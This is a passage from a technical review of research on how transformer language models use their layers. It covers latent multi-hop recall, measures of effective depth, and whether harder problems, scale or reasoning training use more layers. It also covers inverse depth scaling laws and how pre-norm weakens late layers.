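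The order is the same in all six models, as one would expect if the second hop used the result of the first. The answer becomes readable early, between 38% and 51% of the way through the layers. In Llama 3 70B, it appears around layer 31, but MLP updates first promote it as the next token around layer 68. This agrees with the findings of Csordás and colleagues. Both hops occur where layers strongly affect one another, and the layers above turn the result into a prediction.

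The figures are approximate, despite the decimals. Each column averages only the cases in which the method found something, and Patchscopes runs the copied state through additional layers. If a state contained "Lennon" and "spouse" but not yet "Yoko Ono", those layers could complete the recall, and the answer would seem to emerge at an earlier layer than it really did.

Biran and colleagues propose that a model can fail a two-hop question because it completes the first hop too late. By the time the model has identified the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first hop, the layers that store the second fact may already have run. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9 on average for failed questions and at layer 8.9 for correctly answered ones. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, however, it appeared slightly earlier for failed questions.

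Their stronger evidence comes from back-patching. They took a token's state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one and ran the model on from there, which gave the model another chance to retrieve the fact needed for the second hop. This corrected 32–66% of failed questions, depending on the model and the token. A question counted as corrected if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a 32-layer model offers about 500 combinations. If each combination had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by luck, 39% of questions would count as corrected. The result shows that the model could often retrieve the fact, but the percentages are an upper bound on the share of failures that extra passes through the layers could repair.

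Training experiments also suggest that where a model stores a fact affects whether it can combine that fact with another. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models combine facts reliably when the second hop is within what they saw in training, and fail otherwise, even if they know both facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, models fine-tuned on invented facts could not combine two of them but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one. One plausible explanation is that a fact learned only on its own is stored in layers that run before the second hop begins. The successes with one invented and one natural fact are also clean evidence of two-hop reasoning, because the model cannot have memorised the combined answer.

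### Longer chains, and answers that come too early

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found a four-hop chain in a small GPT-2-style model that they trained from scratch on invented people and relationships. A typical question named a person and asked for the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of that person's instructor. They replaced the model's state at the last token with its state from another question in which only one intermediate person differed. Changing the first person mattered mainly in the first layer, changing the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing the third and fourth in successively later layers. Like the pointer network, the model uses each person to look up the next and then no longer needs the earlier name.

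The model needed many training examples to learn this. In the larger of two datasets, three-hop questions took ten times as many examples as two-hop questions, and four-hop questions took a hundred times as many. Introducing questions with fewer hops first reduced the hundredfold increase to fivefold. An ordinary language model may therefore have enough layers for a four-hop chain but too few suitable training examples to learn one.

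Yao and colleagues also prove that some sets of relationships require at least

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

layers for $k$ hops, if the attention pattern does not depend on the person named and $k$ is at most the number of people minus 2. Here $p$ is the number of bits per number, $d$ the width of the residual stream and $H$ the number of heads. For the smallest GPT-2 at 16 bits, the denominator is 8 × 16 × 768 × 12, or about 1.2 million. The theorem would thus demand a second layer only beyond a million hops, so it cannot be why the trained model used a new group of layers for each hop.

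Larger models do not always follow this order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. The bridge entity became readable before the answer on two-hop questions, as Biran and colleagues had found, but the order often reversed on four-hop questions. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject at layer 5.6.

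Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, and later attention layers select among them. If the wording of a question makes an answer likely, that answer would also appear in early layers, whether or not the model later derived it. In either case, a correct answer to a four-hop question does not prove that the model took four steps in sequence. The lower bound requires evidence that the model used the intermediate results, such as the evidence from swapping Texas for California.

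### How many hops models manage without writing

Accuracy on multi-hop questions can still show where chains give out. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models to answer immediately on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. He designed them so that always giving the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. He also tried adding filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question:

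| Model | 2 hops | 2 hops with filler | 3 hops | 3 hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly. The Gemini figures may be too high, because Google does not let users switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted every response that showed any reasoning as wrong, and estimates a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated the results.

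Filler makes the prompt longer but does not raise the limit of L sequential steps. If Gemini answers a three-hop question only when filler is added, it must therefore have had enough layers for that question all along. Something else caused it to fail without filler, perhaps the reliability of each recall or the layer at which a hop began.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared how well models answer questions from memory and from facts stated in the prompt. They built chains of facts from Wikidata and tested each model only on chains for which it could recall every fact. Three large open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt listed the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 other chains, all three correctly answered every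 two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop ones. With the facts in the prompt, Kimi also answered 81% of four-hop questions and 29% of six-hop ones.

This gap fits the idea that hops from memory start too late. A fact in the prompt is available to any layer with a suitable attention head, but a remembered fact may be available only in the layers that store it. Hops through the prompt are also weaker evidence of depth, because a model can join links in pairs and follow a long chain in few layers, as the pointer task showed. To join remembered facts this way, it would have to represent "the spouse of the performer of" as a complete lookup table before identifying the song in the question.

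The kind of task matters as much as the number of hops. Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections. The three large models could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but could name a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. Random choice would succeed about 14% of the time. The two-step task also requires excluding direct neighbours, so failing it does not mean that these models cannot follow two links.

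Smaller models struggle even with simple chains. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, had to follow one link in the prompt and then retrieve a birth year. They reached about 50% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of that difference disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra followed four or five hops in Subramani's informal test, possibly with the help of repeated layers.

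### Sequential below, mostly parallel above

A model can have both the traced chains and independent late layers. A chain of two to four recalls needs only a few dependent layers, and in the open models that Biran and colleagues studied, it appears to end by about the middle layers. Csordás and colleagues accept that known mechanisms span several layers, but they doubt that a model can use the same high-level mechanism sometimes to answer directly and at other times to provide input to another mechanism.

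The Dallas example comes close to a counterexample. Finding the state that contains a city is a complete task, and here its result feeds a second one. But Lindsey and colleagues did not show that the same features produce "Texas" when the question asks only for the state. Back-patching suggests that models often can't reuse results this flexibly, since the second hop may succeed only after a hidden state from a later layer is copied into an earlier one.

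If the upper 40 layers of Llama 3.1 70B worked from the state at the midpoint and did not use one another's updates, the model's longest chain could have at most 41 links. The skipping experiment does not quite establish that limit, because many weak effects can add up. Suppose skipping any one of the 39 layers between the midpoint and the last layer changes the last layer's update by 10%. If these changes are unrelated and add, removing all 39 influences together would change the update by about 62%. Running the whole upper half from a single input, with every update at full size, would measure the combined effect directly.

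## Whether harder problems, larger models or reasoning training use more layers

Even if most chains of dependent steps end by the middle of a network, a model could still use its upper layers for harder problems that need longer chains. Averages over ordinary text could hide this adaptive depth use, because most tokens are easy to predict. Several groups have therefore compared easy problems with hard ones, small models with large ones, and ordinary models with those trained to reason at length.

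### A score for average depth

Csordás and colleagues reduced their layer-skipping experiment on later tokens to one number per problem. If the importance $e_l$ of layer $l$ is the average change that skipping it causes in later layers' updates, the depth score is

$$d = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,e_l}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} e_m},$$

the average layer number weighted by importance. If only layers 2 and 3 of a four-layer model matter, and matter equally, the score is 2.5. If only layers 3 and 4 do, it is 3.5.

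The test used 20 problems from each difficulty level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 20 questions for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop factual questions. Llama 3.1 70B's score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops. The 8B version and the Qwen 3 models gave the same result.

The score can miss some kinds of adaptive use of layers. In a four-layer model, if only layers 2 and 3 matter for an easy problem and all four matter for a hard one, equally in each case, the score is 2.5 both times. The score also counts only effects on tokens after a point within the answer, so it leaves out the prediction of the answer's first token. On a multi-hop question, the model should have finished its hops by the time it predicts that token.

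### Model size and the choice of threshold

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang compared twelve Qwen2.5 models. There were four sizes, each in a base version, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its R1 model. The tasks were HellaSwag, GSM8K and the much harder AIME 2024. For each model and task they applied their three definitions of effective depth, one based on the cosine and two on the logit lens. Averaged over versions and tasks, their results come to:

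| Model size | Layers | Cosine turns positive | KL below half its maximum | Top-five overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 18.0 (64%) | 22.9 (82%) | 24.1 (86%) |
| 7B | 28 | 17.2 (62%) | 25.0 (89%) | 25.9 (92%) |
| 14B | 48 | 30.1 (63%) | 41.6 (87%) | 45.7 (95%) |
| 32B | 64 | 45.1 (70%) | 59.0 (92%) | 60.8 (95%) |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the effective share of layers stays about the same as models grow, so larger models have more layers that build no new features. The cosine measure supports this, since the number of layers past the threshold rises from 10 in the smallest models to 19 in the largest. But by the overlap measure, only two to four layers are past the threshold at any size, so nearly all the extra layers in larger models would count as effective. The comparison also covers only three depths, because the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers.

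The thresholds are arbitrary. An overlap of 0.3 means that the lens shares an average of 1.5 of its top five tokens with the final prediction, and a stricter threshold would give a later layer. Half of the maximum is an unreliable criterion because a single early spike can set the maximum. If the divergence at seven successive layers is 12, 5, 9, 8, 7, 4 and 1, it first falls below half its maximum at the second layer, although the prediction settles much later. Something similar may explain the result of 2 of 28 layers noted earlier for the 1.5B model trained on R1's reasoning. The table omits that result. The cosine also gave an outlier for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 17 layers on both HellaSwag and AIME but 12 on GSM8K, whose difficulty lies between theirs.

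Task difficulty has a small effect in these results. On average, the cosine turned positive 62% of the way through the layers on HellaSwag and 66% on both GSM8K and AIME. In the three 14B models, it turned positive three to five layers later on the maths tasks than on HellaSwag. But these models did not use more layers on AIME than on GSM8K, so the difference may reflect the change from everyday text to maths rather than difficulty.

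*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used the same two lens measures to compare questions about tables with GSM8K. By KL divergence, five of seven models settled one to five layers later on tables, but Llama 3.1 8B settled three layers earlier. The overlap measure showed no consistent difference. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the paper's KL measure gave 23 of 28 layers, while Hu and colleagues found 26 for the instruction-tuned version. This three-layer gap between studies is as large as most of the gaps between tasks.

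Another way to study scale is to count how many steps a model can complete without writing them out. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu (2026) gave models path-finding problems on graphs that required a known number of planning steps, and trained or prompted them without showing the intermediate steps. Tiny transformers trained from scratch found strategies of up to three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after finetuning, and GPT-5.4 reached seven when the prompt contained examples. The far larger models therefore managed only two to four more steps than the tiny ones.

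The number of layers does not seem to have stopped the models from learning strategies of more than five steps. Five steps was the most they learned in training, but a learned strategy worked on problems of up to eight steps. A model that can carry out eight steps must already have had enough layers for six, but it could not discover a six-step strategy from final answers alone.

### Easy and hard tokens

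The evidence for adaptive use of depth looks stronger when one compares tokens instead of whole problems. Gupta and colleagues found that determiners reach the top of the tuned lens's ranking at much earlier layers than nouns and verbs. They also examined answers of several tokens, such as "New York City". For three-token answers from Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the first token reached the top at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Gupta and colleagues call this complexity-driven depth use. The later tokens are much easier to predict, since "City" is a likely continuation of "New York" even without the question.

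Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, found similar differences within the written reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with 36 layers. They measured when predictions settled using the logit lens and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. Words such as "and" and "is" often settled early. Tokens that followed "+" or "=" settled late, as did the answer, "13", when it first appeared. When "13" appeared again, it settled earlier, presumably because the model could copy it.

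A deep-thinking token is a token whose prediction first comes close to the final prediction in the last 15% of the layers. In most of the models and tests studied, answers with a larger share of these tokens were more often correct, with an average correlation of 0.69. But each correlation was calculated from only five groups of answers, and the result depends on the measure of distance between predictions. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.87 with Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.70 with KL divergence.

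Both studies rely on lenses, so a token that settles late may need more computation or may only have been unreadable until then.

Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, studied how many layers a pretrained model needs to answer a question. For each question, they used a search program to try skipping and repeating layers. For more than 75% of the questions that the intact model answered correctly, the search found a shorter sequence of layers that also gave the right answer.

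This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search checked every attempt against the right answer. If each altered model guessed among four options, ten attempts would include a correct guess 94% of the time. The results seem partly due to such luck. When the program could both skip and repeat layers, all six models reached exactly 95.8% on the easier part of the ARC science test, although their original scores ranged from 25% to 76%. They scored even higher on the harder part. Also, even when skipping layers does no harm, the intact model may still use them.

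The search gives weak evidence that hard problems benefit from more layers. On the hardest of five levels of maths problems, repeating layers raised the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B's score from 12.4% to 21.6%, while skipping layers raised it to 13.4%. On the easiest level, skipping helped more. The instruction-tuned 3B model also gained more from repetition on the hardest level, but the other four models gained more from skipping.

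### Following a family relation through the network

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, by Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, uses a task whose difficulty can be set exactly. Each prompt is a short story about a family. For example, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the last sentence begins "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model must complete with "daughter". The stories contain 2 to 10 relations, with 100 stories of each length. Every answer is a single token, so the model cannot write intermediate steps.

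They first applied the logit lens to pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most of the smaller models, accuracy started rising at the same layer for all story lengths but stayed poor. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for shorter stories than for longer ones.

A difference in final accuracy could account for part of this gap. Suppose accuracy starts to rise at layer 20 for both kinds of story and increases steadily to 80% for short stories and 20% for long ones by layer 28. Accuracy then reaches 10% at layer 21 for short stories and at layer 24 for long ones, although the model began to find answers at the same layer.

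Their second method, activation patching, tracks where information is rather than when the answer becomes readable. They changed one word in a story, for instance "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed from "brother" to "uncle". They then ran the altered story again, but at one layer and one token they inserted the state from the original story and let the remaining layers run. If D is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, the recovery score is

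$$R = \max\left(0,\ \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{altered}}}\right).$$

If D is 4 for the original story, −2 for the altered one and 1 after patching, then R = 3/6 = 0.5, so the patch has reversed half of the drop in D.

Patching the changed word before the first layer restores the answer completely. R falls when the word is patched at later layers, because other tokens have already taken in information from the altered word and the patch doesn't correct them. When the final token is patched instead, R starts near zero and rises across layers as information about the word arrives there. Where R is low at both tokens, the information is passing through other tokens, so the number of such layers indicates how much depth the model uses to mix information across the text.

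In most pretrained models, information left the changed word at an earlier layer when the story was longer. In the main experiment, it also reached the final token earlier, which suggests that the mixing shifted to earlier layers rather than using more of them. When Curth and colleagues repeated the test with more varied relations, information still left the word earlier in longer stories but did not reach the final token earlier, which is better evidence that longer chains use more layers.

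The stories in the main experiment may not have required longer chains of computation. They contained only brothers and sisters until one altered word made the answer "uncle" or "aunt". A model could answer correctly by checking for any relation other than brother or sister, and a single attention layer can check all the relations at once. A word in a longer story is also usually followed by more tokens that can attend to it, which could make its information spread earlier even without harder reasoning.

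### What finetuning changes

The effect is clearer in models trained on the task. Curth and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. In full finetuning, training can change every weight. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), it leaves the original weights alone and adjusts small added matrices, in this case only in the attention sublayers. All the models learned to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on, but the two methods differed in other respects:

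| | LoRA | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Layer where the correct answer becomes readable | Similar for all story lengths | Later for longer stories |
| Layers used to mix information across tokens | More for longer stories | More for longer stories, and more overall |
| Stories of 11–15 relations, longer than any in training | No loss of accuracy | Lower accuracy |
| GPT-2 Large's perplexity on Wikipedia text (15.6 before) | 15.7 | Over 1,000 |

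The best evidence of adaptive depth use thus comes from fully finetuned models, but these can no longer predict ordinary text. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general model needs some layers for other work, such as assembling words from tokens, which leaves fewer for a hard problem. LoRA sometimes damaged general ability too, raising Pythia-410M's perplexity from 14.6 to 137.

They also suggest that the fully finetuned models fail on longer stories because stories of the lengths seen in training already require the models' whole depth. That is plausible for a model that works through a story one relation at a time. But the failures could also come from overfitting, since full finetuning changes every weight to fit 1,000 examples, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

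LoRA's success on long stories does not require many extra layers, since combining 15 relations in pairs takes only four rounds. The longer stories were also easier than one would expect from their length. Because the families spanned only three generations, long stories contained more sibling relations, which rarely change the answer. They may also have offered other shortcuts.

Csordás and colleagues had less success when they finetuned all the weights of an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on arithmetic for 10,000 steps. Their summary measures suggested that the model now used much more of its depth, but individual examples showed a change mainly at the last one or two tokens before the answer. They also trained ordinary transformers on arithmetic from scratch. In the four examples they inspected by hand, these models did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. The models used more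 layers for the answer when the training loss excluded their predictions of the question, which is largely unpredictable.

Transformers therefore seem able to learn to use more layers for harder problems, but training on general text seems to do little to encourage this. The evidence is still limited, because the from-scratch models were small and trained on one kind of problem.

### Why the results disagree

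Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues found no effect of difficulty because they averaged their measures over many tokens, most of which may be easy even in a hard solution. If five tokens in a 200-token answer each used 20 more layers on a harder problem, the average would rise by only half a layer.

The studies also measure different kinds of difficulty. An AIME problem is harder than a GSM8K problem partly because its solution has more steps, but once a model writes those steps down, each may be as simple as a step in an easier solution. In that case, the harder problem takes more tokens but not more depth per token. In the family stories, the model cannot write out intermediate steps, so a longer chain leaves more work for a single forward pass.

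These differences do not explain everything. Csordás and colleagues found no trend on MQuAKE either, even though its questions have a known number of hops and short answers. The choice of measure also matters. When Curth and colleagues applied the older measures (the relative size of updates and their cosine with the residual stream) to their own stories, the results for pretrained models were small and inconsistent. In some middle and later layers, updates were slightly larger for longer stories when averaged over all tokens, but not at the final token, where one would expect most of the computation. For the finetuned models, the cosine was clearly lower for longer stories.

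Even on a controlled task, therefore, some measures do not show pretrained models adapting their use of depth. The best reading of the evidence is that some larger pretrained models adapt it a little, mostly in how they move information between tokens. A large increase in effective depth on hard problems would probably have appeared in at least some of the averages.

### Reasoning training and written reasoning

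Hu and colleagues found no sign that models trained to reason at length use more layers per token, although these models are much better at hard problems. The layer where the cosine turned positive differed by at most four layers between a base model and its version trained on R1's reasoning, apart from the outlier on GSM8K. After this training, that layer was up to one layer later in the 1.5B model and up to four layers earlier in the 32B model.

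Layer deletion gives a similar result. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed one layer at a time from four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B: a base model, an instruction-tuned model, one trained on R1's reasoning, and one trained by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Removing layer 23 from the Qwen models, or layer 15 or 18 from most of the Llama models, greatly reduced accuracy on maths problems. The same layers mattered after each kind of training and at all five difficulty levels. On a test of factual recall, no layer away from the start or end of the model was nearly as important.

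The result shows that certain layers stay important after further training, but the training could still change how other layers work together. As in other deletion tests on long answers, the size of the losses is a poor measure of how many layers each token needs.

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B at its low, medium and high reasoning settings, which differ only in the instructions the model receives. At higher settings it answered more questions correctly, but a smaller share of its tokens settled late. They suggest that the model shifts computation from deeper layers to longer reasoning. The share could also fall because longer reasoning contains more connecting words and repetition, even if the hard tokens use as many layers as before.

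Hu and colleagues infer that reasoning models improve because they can reason over longer texts, not because they compute more deeply for each token. This is plausible because writing more tokens can add far more sequential computation than using more layers. If training made all 64 of Qwen2.5-32B's layers effective, instead of the 47 that the cosine gives on GSM8K, one pass would have 36% more sequential layer-steps. Writing 2,000 tokens allows up to 94,000 layer-steps even if only 47 layers are effective.

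Theory also supports a role for the length of written reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that no training method can compress the reasoning for an inherently serial task into a few tokens. But if a task is shallow enough to solve in a single pass, the model loses nothing when its written reasoning is erased.

But a stable ratio does not show that written reasoning helps by adding sequential steps. Written reasoning may also help a model recall relevant facts, or keep a result where every layer can read it when the model produces the next token. Training can also improve a model's answers without more writing, by making the computation in the same layers more accurate. The ratio could stay the same in each case.

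Comparing answers with and without written reasoning does not fully separate these explanations either. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* reports 68–95% accuracy on MMLU and ARC from models limited to 32 tokens, so these tests evidently do not require long reasoning. But 32 tokens allow 32 forward passes, and a model could use some of them to write down an intermediate result.

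## What extra layers buy, and whether design can change it

Deeper models generally do better, although most of them tolerate the loss of almost any single layer. Csordás and colleagues compared the layer counts and scores of 132 base models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Depth predicted performance even after they controlled for other scale-related factors. A comparison across model families cannot fully separate depth from better data and training, but the extra layers seem to do something useful.

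Petty and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *The Impact of Depth and Width on Transformer Language Model Generalization* (2023). They trained models with equal numbers of parameters, making some deeper and narrower than others. The deeper models were better at combining familiar elements in new ways, but the benefit of each added layer shrank quickly. Csordás and colleagues cite the paper for a stronger claim, that increasing depth does not help with such tasks.

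### Composition, smooth steps or averaging

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, by Yizhou Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, describes three ways extra layers could lower the loss. One is compositional assembly, in which each layer builds more abstract features from those below it, so a deeper model can compute things a shallower one cannot. In that case, how fast the loss falls with depth depends on the structure of the data.

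In procedural assembly, the residual stream follows a smooth path from input to output, and each layer takes one step along it. With more layers, the steps are smaller and follow the path more closely, as a polygon with more sides comes closer to a circle. The last possibility is ensemble averaging, as in the network of four votes.

Averaging leads to a simple law. Suppose each of L layers contributes 1/L of the answer, and layer $l$'s estimate is off by $\varepsilon_l$. If these errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the error of the final answer is

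$$e = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\varepsilon_l, \qquad \mathbb{E}[e^2] = \frac{1}{L^2}\cdot L\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{L}.$$

The loss is lowest at the best possible answer, where its slope is zero, so a small error $e$ raises it in proportion to $e^2$. Since $e$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers, the part of the loss that comes from limited depth is proportional to $1/L$.

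Once training has converged, the depth-related loss falls faster with depth under smooth steps than under averaging. A step of length 1/L along a curve misses the curve by an amount proportional to 1/L². If the L errors are independent, they add up to a total error proportional to $\sqrt{L}/L^2 = L^{-3/2}$, and the loss falls as 1/L³. If they all point the same way, the total error is proportional to 1/L and the loss to 1/L². Doubling the depth would therefore halve the depth-related loss under averaging, but reduce it to an eighth or a quarter under smooth steps.

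Under the 1/L law, a model can have removable layers and still benefit from its depth. Removing one layer from an 80-layer ensemble raises the depth-related part of the loss by 1.3%, while removing forty doubles it.

### Fitting the law to real models

To test the law, Yizhou Liu and colleagues used results from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of how loss depends on model size and training data. They gave width, depth and data a term each:

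$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + \mathcal{L}_0.$$

Here $m$ is the width of the residual stream, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid. They dropped the 40 results with the highest loss and fitted the remaining 203. The fitted exponents were 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth, 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. On average, the formula was off by 0.4%. Independent errors from smooth steps would produce a depth exponent of 3, which is six standard errors from the fitted value.

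The main weakness is that the Chinchilla models get wider as they get deeper. Their depth grows roughly as $m^{0.67}$, so a depth term of $L^{-1.2}$ falls as about $m^{-0.8}$, and the fit has to separate this from a width term of $m^{-0.98}$. Refitting the formula to resampled data gave an average depth exponent of 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02. These estimates should centre on the original estimate of 1.2, so the small spread probably overstates the precision.

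The law agrees with an independent result. If the width and depth exponents are both 1, the loss for a given number of parameters is lowest when width and depth grow in proportion. The number of parameters $N$ is proportional to $m^2L$, so the loss due to limited size would then fall as $N^{-1/3}$. Chinchilla's estimate was $N^{-0.34}$.

### What the update angles say about composition

Smooth steps and averaging both predict that each layer will make a smaller change in deeper models. Yizhou Liu and colleagues used 2 million tokens of web text to measure the angle by which each layer of Pythia-410M turns the residual stream. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90°, and most layers in between turned it by about 26°. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The rest hardly changed in the middle layers, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. As Pythia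 models got deeper, the average angle in the middle layers shrank roughly in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of layers.

They conclude that most layers do not compose, reasoning that composition should let easy tokens stop changing early. But a model might keep changing a token's state after its answer is settled. A chain can also consist of equal steps, as in the pointer network, where every layer turns the stream by the same angle.

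Neighbouring updates were nearly at right angles to each other, which is evidence against a smooth path. This fits averaging only if each layer's error is large compared with what the layers have in common. Patrawala and colleagues found opposition between neighbouring updates, which suggests that the errors may not be independent, although the derivation of the 1/L law assumes they are.

### Teachers and students

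To separate smooth steps from averaging, Yizhou Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks, with 6 to 48 layers and no attention, to imitate a 128-layer "teacher" network. In one version, all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so its state followed a smooth path. In the other, each layer had its own random weights, and the state moved more like a random walk.

With the random-walk teacher, the students' loss fell with an exponent close to 1. Their updates resembled those of language models: the angles were even and shrank as 1/L, and neighbouring updates were nearly perpendicular. With the smooth teacher, the exponent was about 3 once training converged. It was close to 1 early in training and when sharply peaked teacher predictions slowed learning.

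An exponent of 1 can therefore also come from smooth steps that are not yet fully trained. Yizhou Liu and colleagues set this explanation aside because they want to explain the loss that remains after training converges. This leaves a gap in their argument, because language models also have to learn many sharply peaked predictions. The remaining evidence against a smooth path is mainly the angles between updates, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

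### Groups of layers that still compose

The paper also allows for a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers perform different functions in sequence, with averaging inside each group. For example, the researchers gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and corrupted the tokens for "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored one hidden state at a time from the normal run, and states in two groups of layers helped recover the answer. The researchers interpret the earlier group as recalling facts about the Space Needle and the later one as extracting the city.

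Suppose a model has five such groups. With 20 layers, each group has four, and with 80 layers, each has sixteen. If the layers within a group work independently, both models have a serial depth of five, but the larger model's depth-related loss is a quarter of the smaller one's. Inverse depth scaling is therefore compatible with chains, but it suggests that extra layers mostly make existing steps more accurate instead of adding new ones.

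### Averaging from nonlinear attention

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, asked why layers would behave like an ensemble. They trained small attention-only models on prompts containing many labeled examples. The easy task was to copy the label of the example that matched a test input, and the harder one was to average the labels of the two closest examples.

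They compared ordinary attention with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step. Softmax lets a layer put nearly all its weight on one token, and a single layer with softmax solved the easy task. Linear attention cannot ignore irrelevant tokens in this way. Its loss on the easy task fell with depth, with exponents between about 1.1 and 3.3 depending on how the data varied.

On the harder task, linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax, the loss kept falling towards a floor with an exponent close to 1, whatever the data distribution. Peng and colleagues split this loss into two parts:

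$$R_L = C_L + \frac{A_L - C_L}{L}.$$

$A_L$ is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction, and $C_L$ is the average product of two different layers' errors. If $A_L$ is 1 and $C_L$ is 0.2, the loss is 0.4 with four layers and 0.22 with forty. The 0.2 is an error that all the layers share, so averaging over more layers doesn't remove it.

This formula holds for any average of L predictions, so it implies the 1/L law only if $A_L$ and $C_L$ approach constants as depth grows. Peng and colleagues found experimentally that they do, and say that the formula explains the law but does not prove it.

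In their main model, every layer reads the same fixed examples, so the layers form a parallel ensemble by construction. The experiment therefore cannot show that a network that could learn to compute in sequential steps would learn to average instead. They saw similar behaviour when each layer read the state produced by the previous one, which is better evidence, but these models still had no MLPs.

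### How a growing residual stream weakens late layers

The usual pre-norm design may itself discourage chains, because the residual stream grows from layer to layer while each layer reads a copy rescaled to a standard size. If $u_l$ is the update of a single sublayer, a small change in the stream passes through according to

$$\frac{\partial h_{l+1}}{\partial h_l} = I + \frac{\partial u_l}{\partial\,\text{Norm}(h_l)} \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{Norm}(h_l)}{\partial h_l}.$$

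The last factor shrinks as the stream's norm grows. When the norm is ten times as large, the same change to the stream alters the layer's input only a tenth as much. The second term therefore approaches zero, leaving the identity matrix $I$. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weak contribution of deep layers to this process.

The second term is also the matrix $J$ from the swapping experiments, which describes how a layer responds to what earlier layers wrote. A growing stream therefore weakens each layer's dependence on earlier layers, which a chain of steps requires. Late layers can still be useful, because in a sum of 80 equal updates the last counts as much as the first. Pre-norm may therefore push models towards averaging, which would connect the curse of depth with the 1/L law.

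Training could counteract the growth by giving later layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues note that weight decay discourages this.

The clearest evidence that pre-norm matters comes from two 130-million-parameter models that Sun and colleagues trained from scratch. One used pre-norm and the other post-norm, an older design that normalises the stream itself after each addition. In the pre-norm model, neighbouring deep layers had similar states, and removing almost any layer after the first did little harm. In the post-norm model, it was the early layers that had similar states and could be removed with little harm. BERT-Large, a post-norm model from 2018, also depended more on its later layers than on its early ones.

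In Llama-2-7B, the derivatives of deep layers approached the identity. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that these layers don't transform their input meaningfully, but a layer with an identity derivative can still add something important to its input, as every layer of the four-digit network does.

Increasing nominal depth seems to make layers contribute less. In controlled training runs that measured layer use as well as loss, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that layers in deeper models scored lower on usefulness and causal influence and higher on redundancy.

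### Scaling down the normalised input

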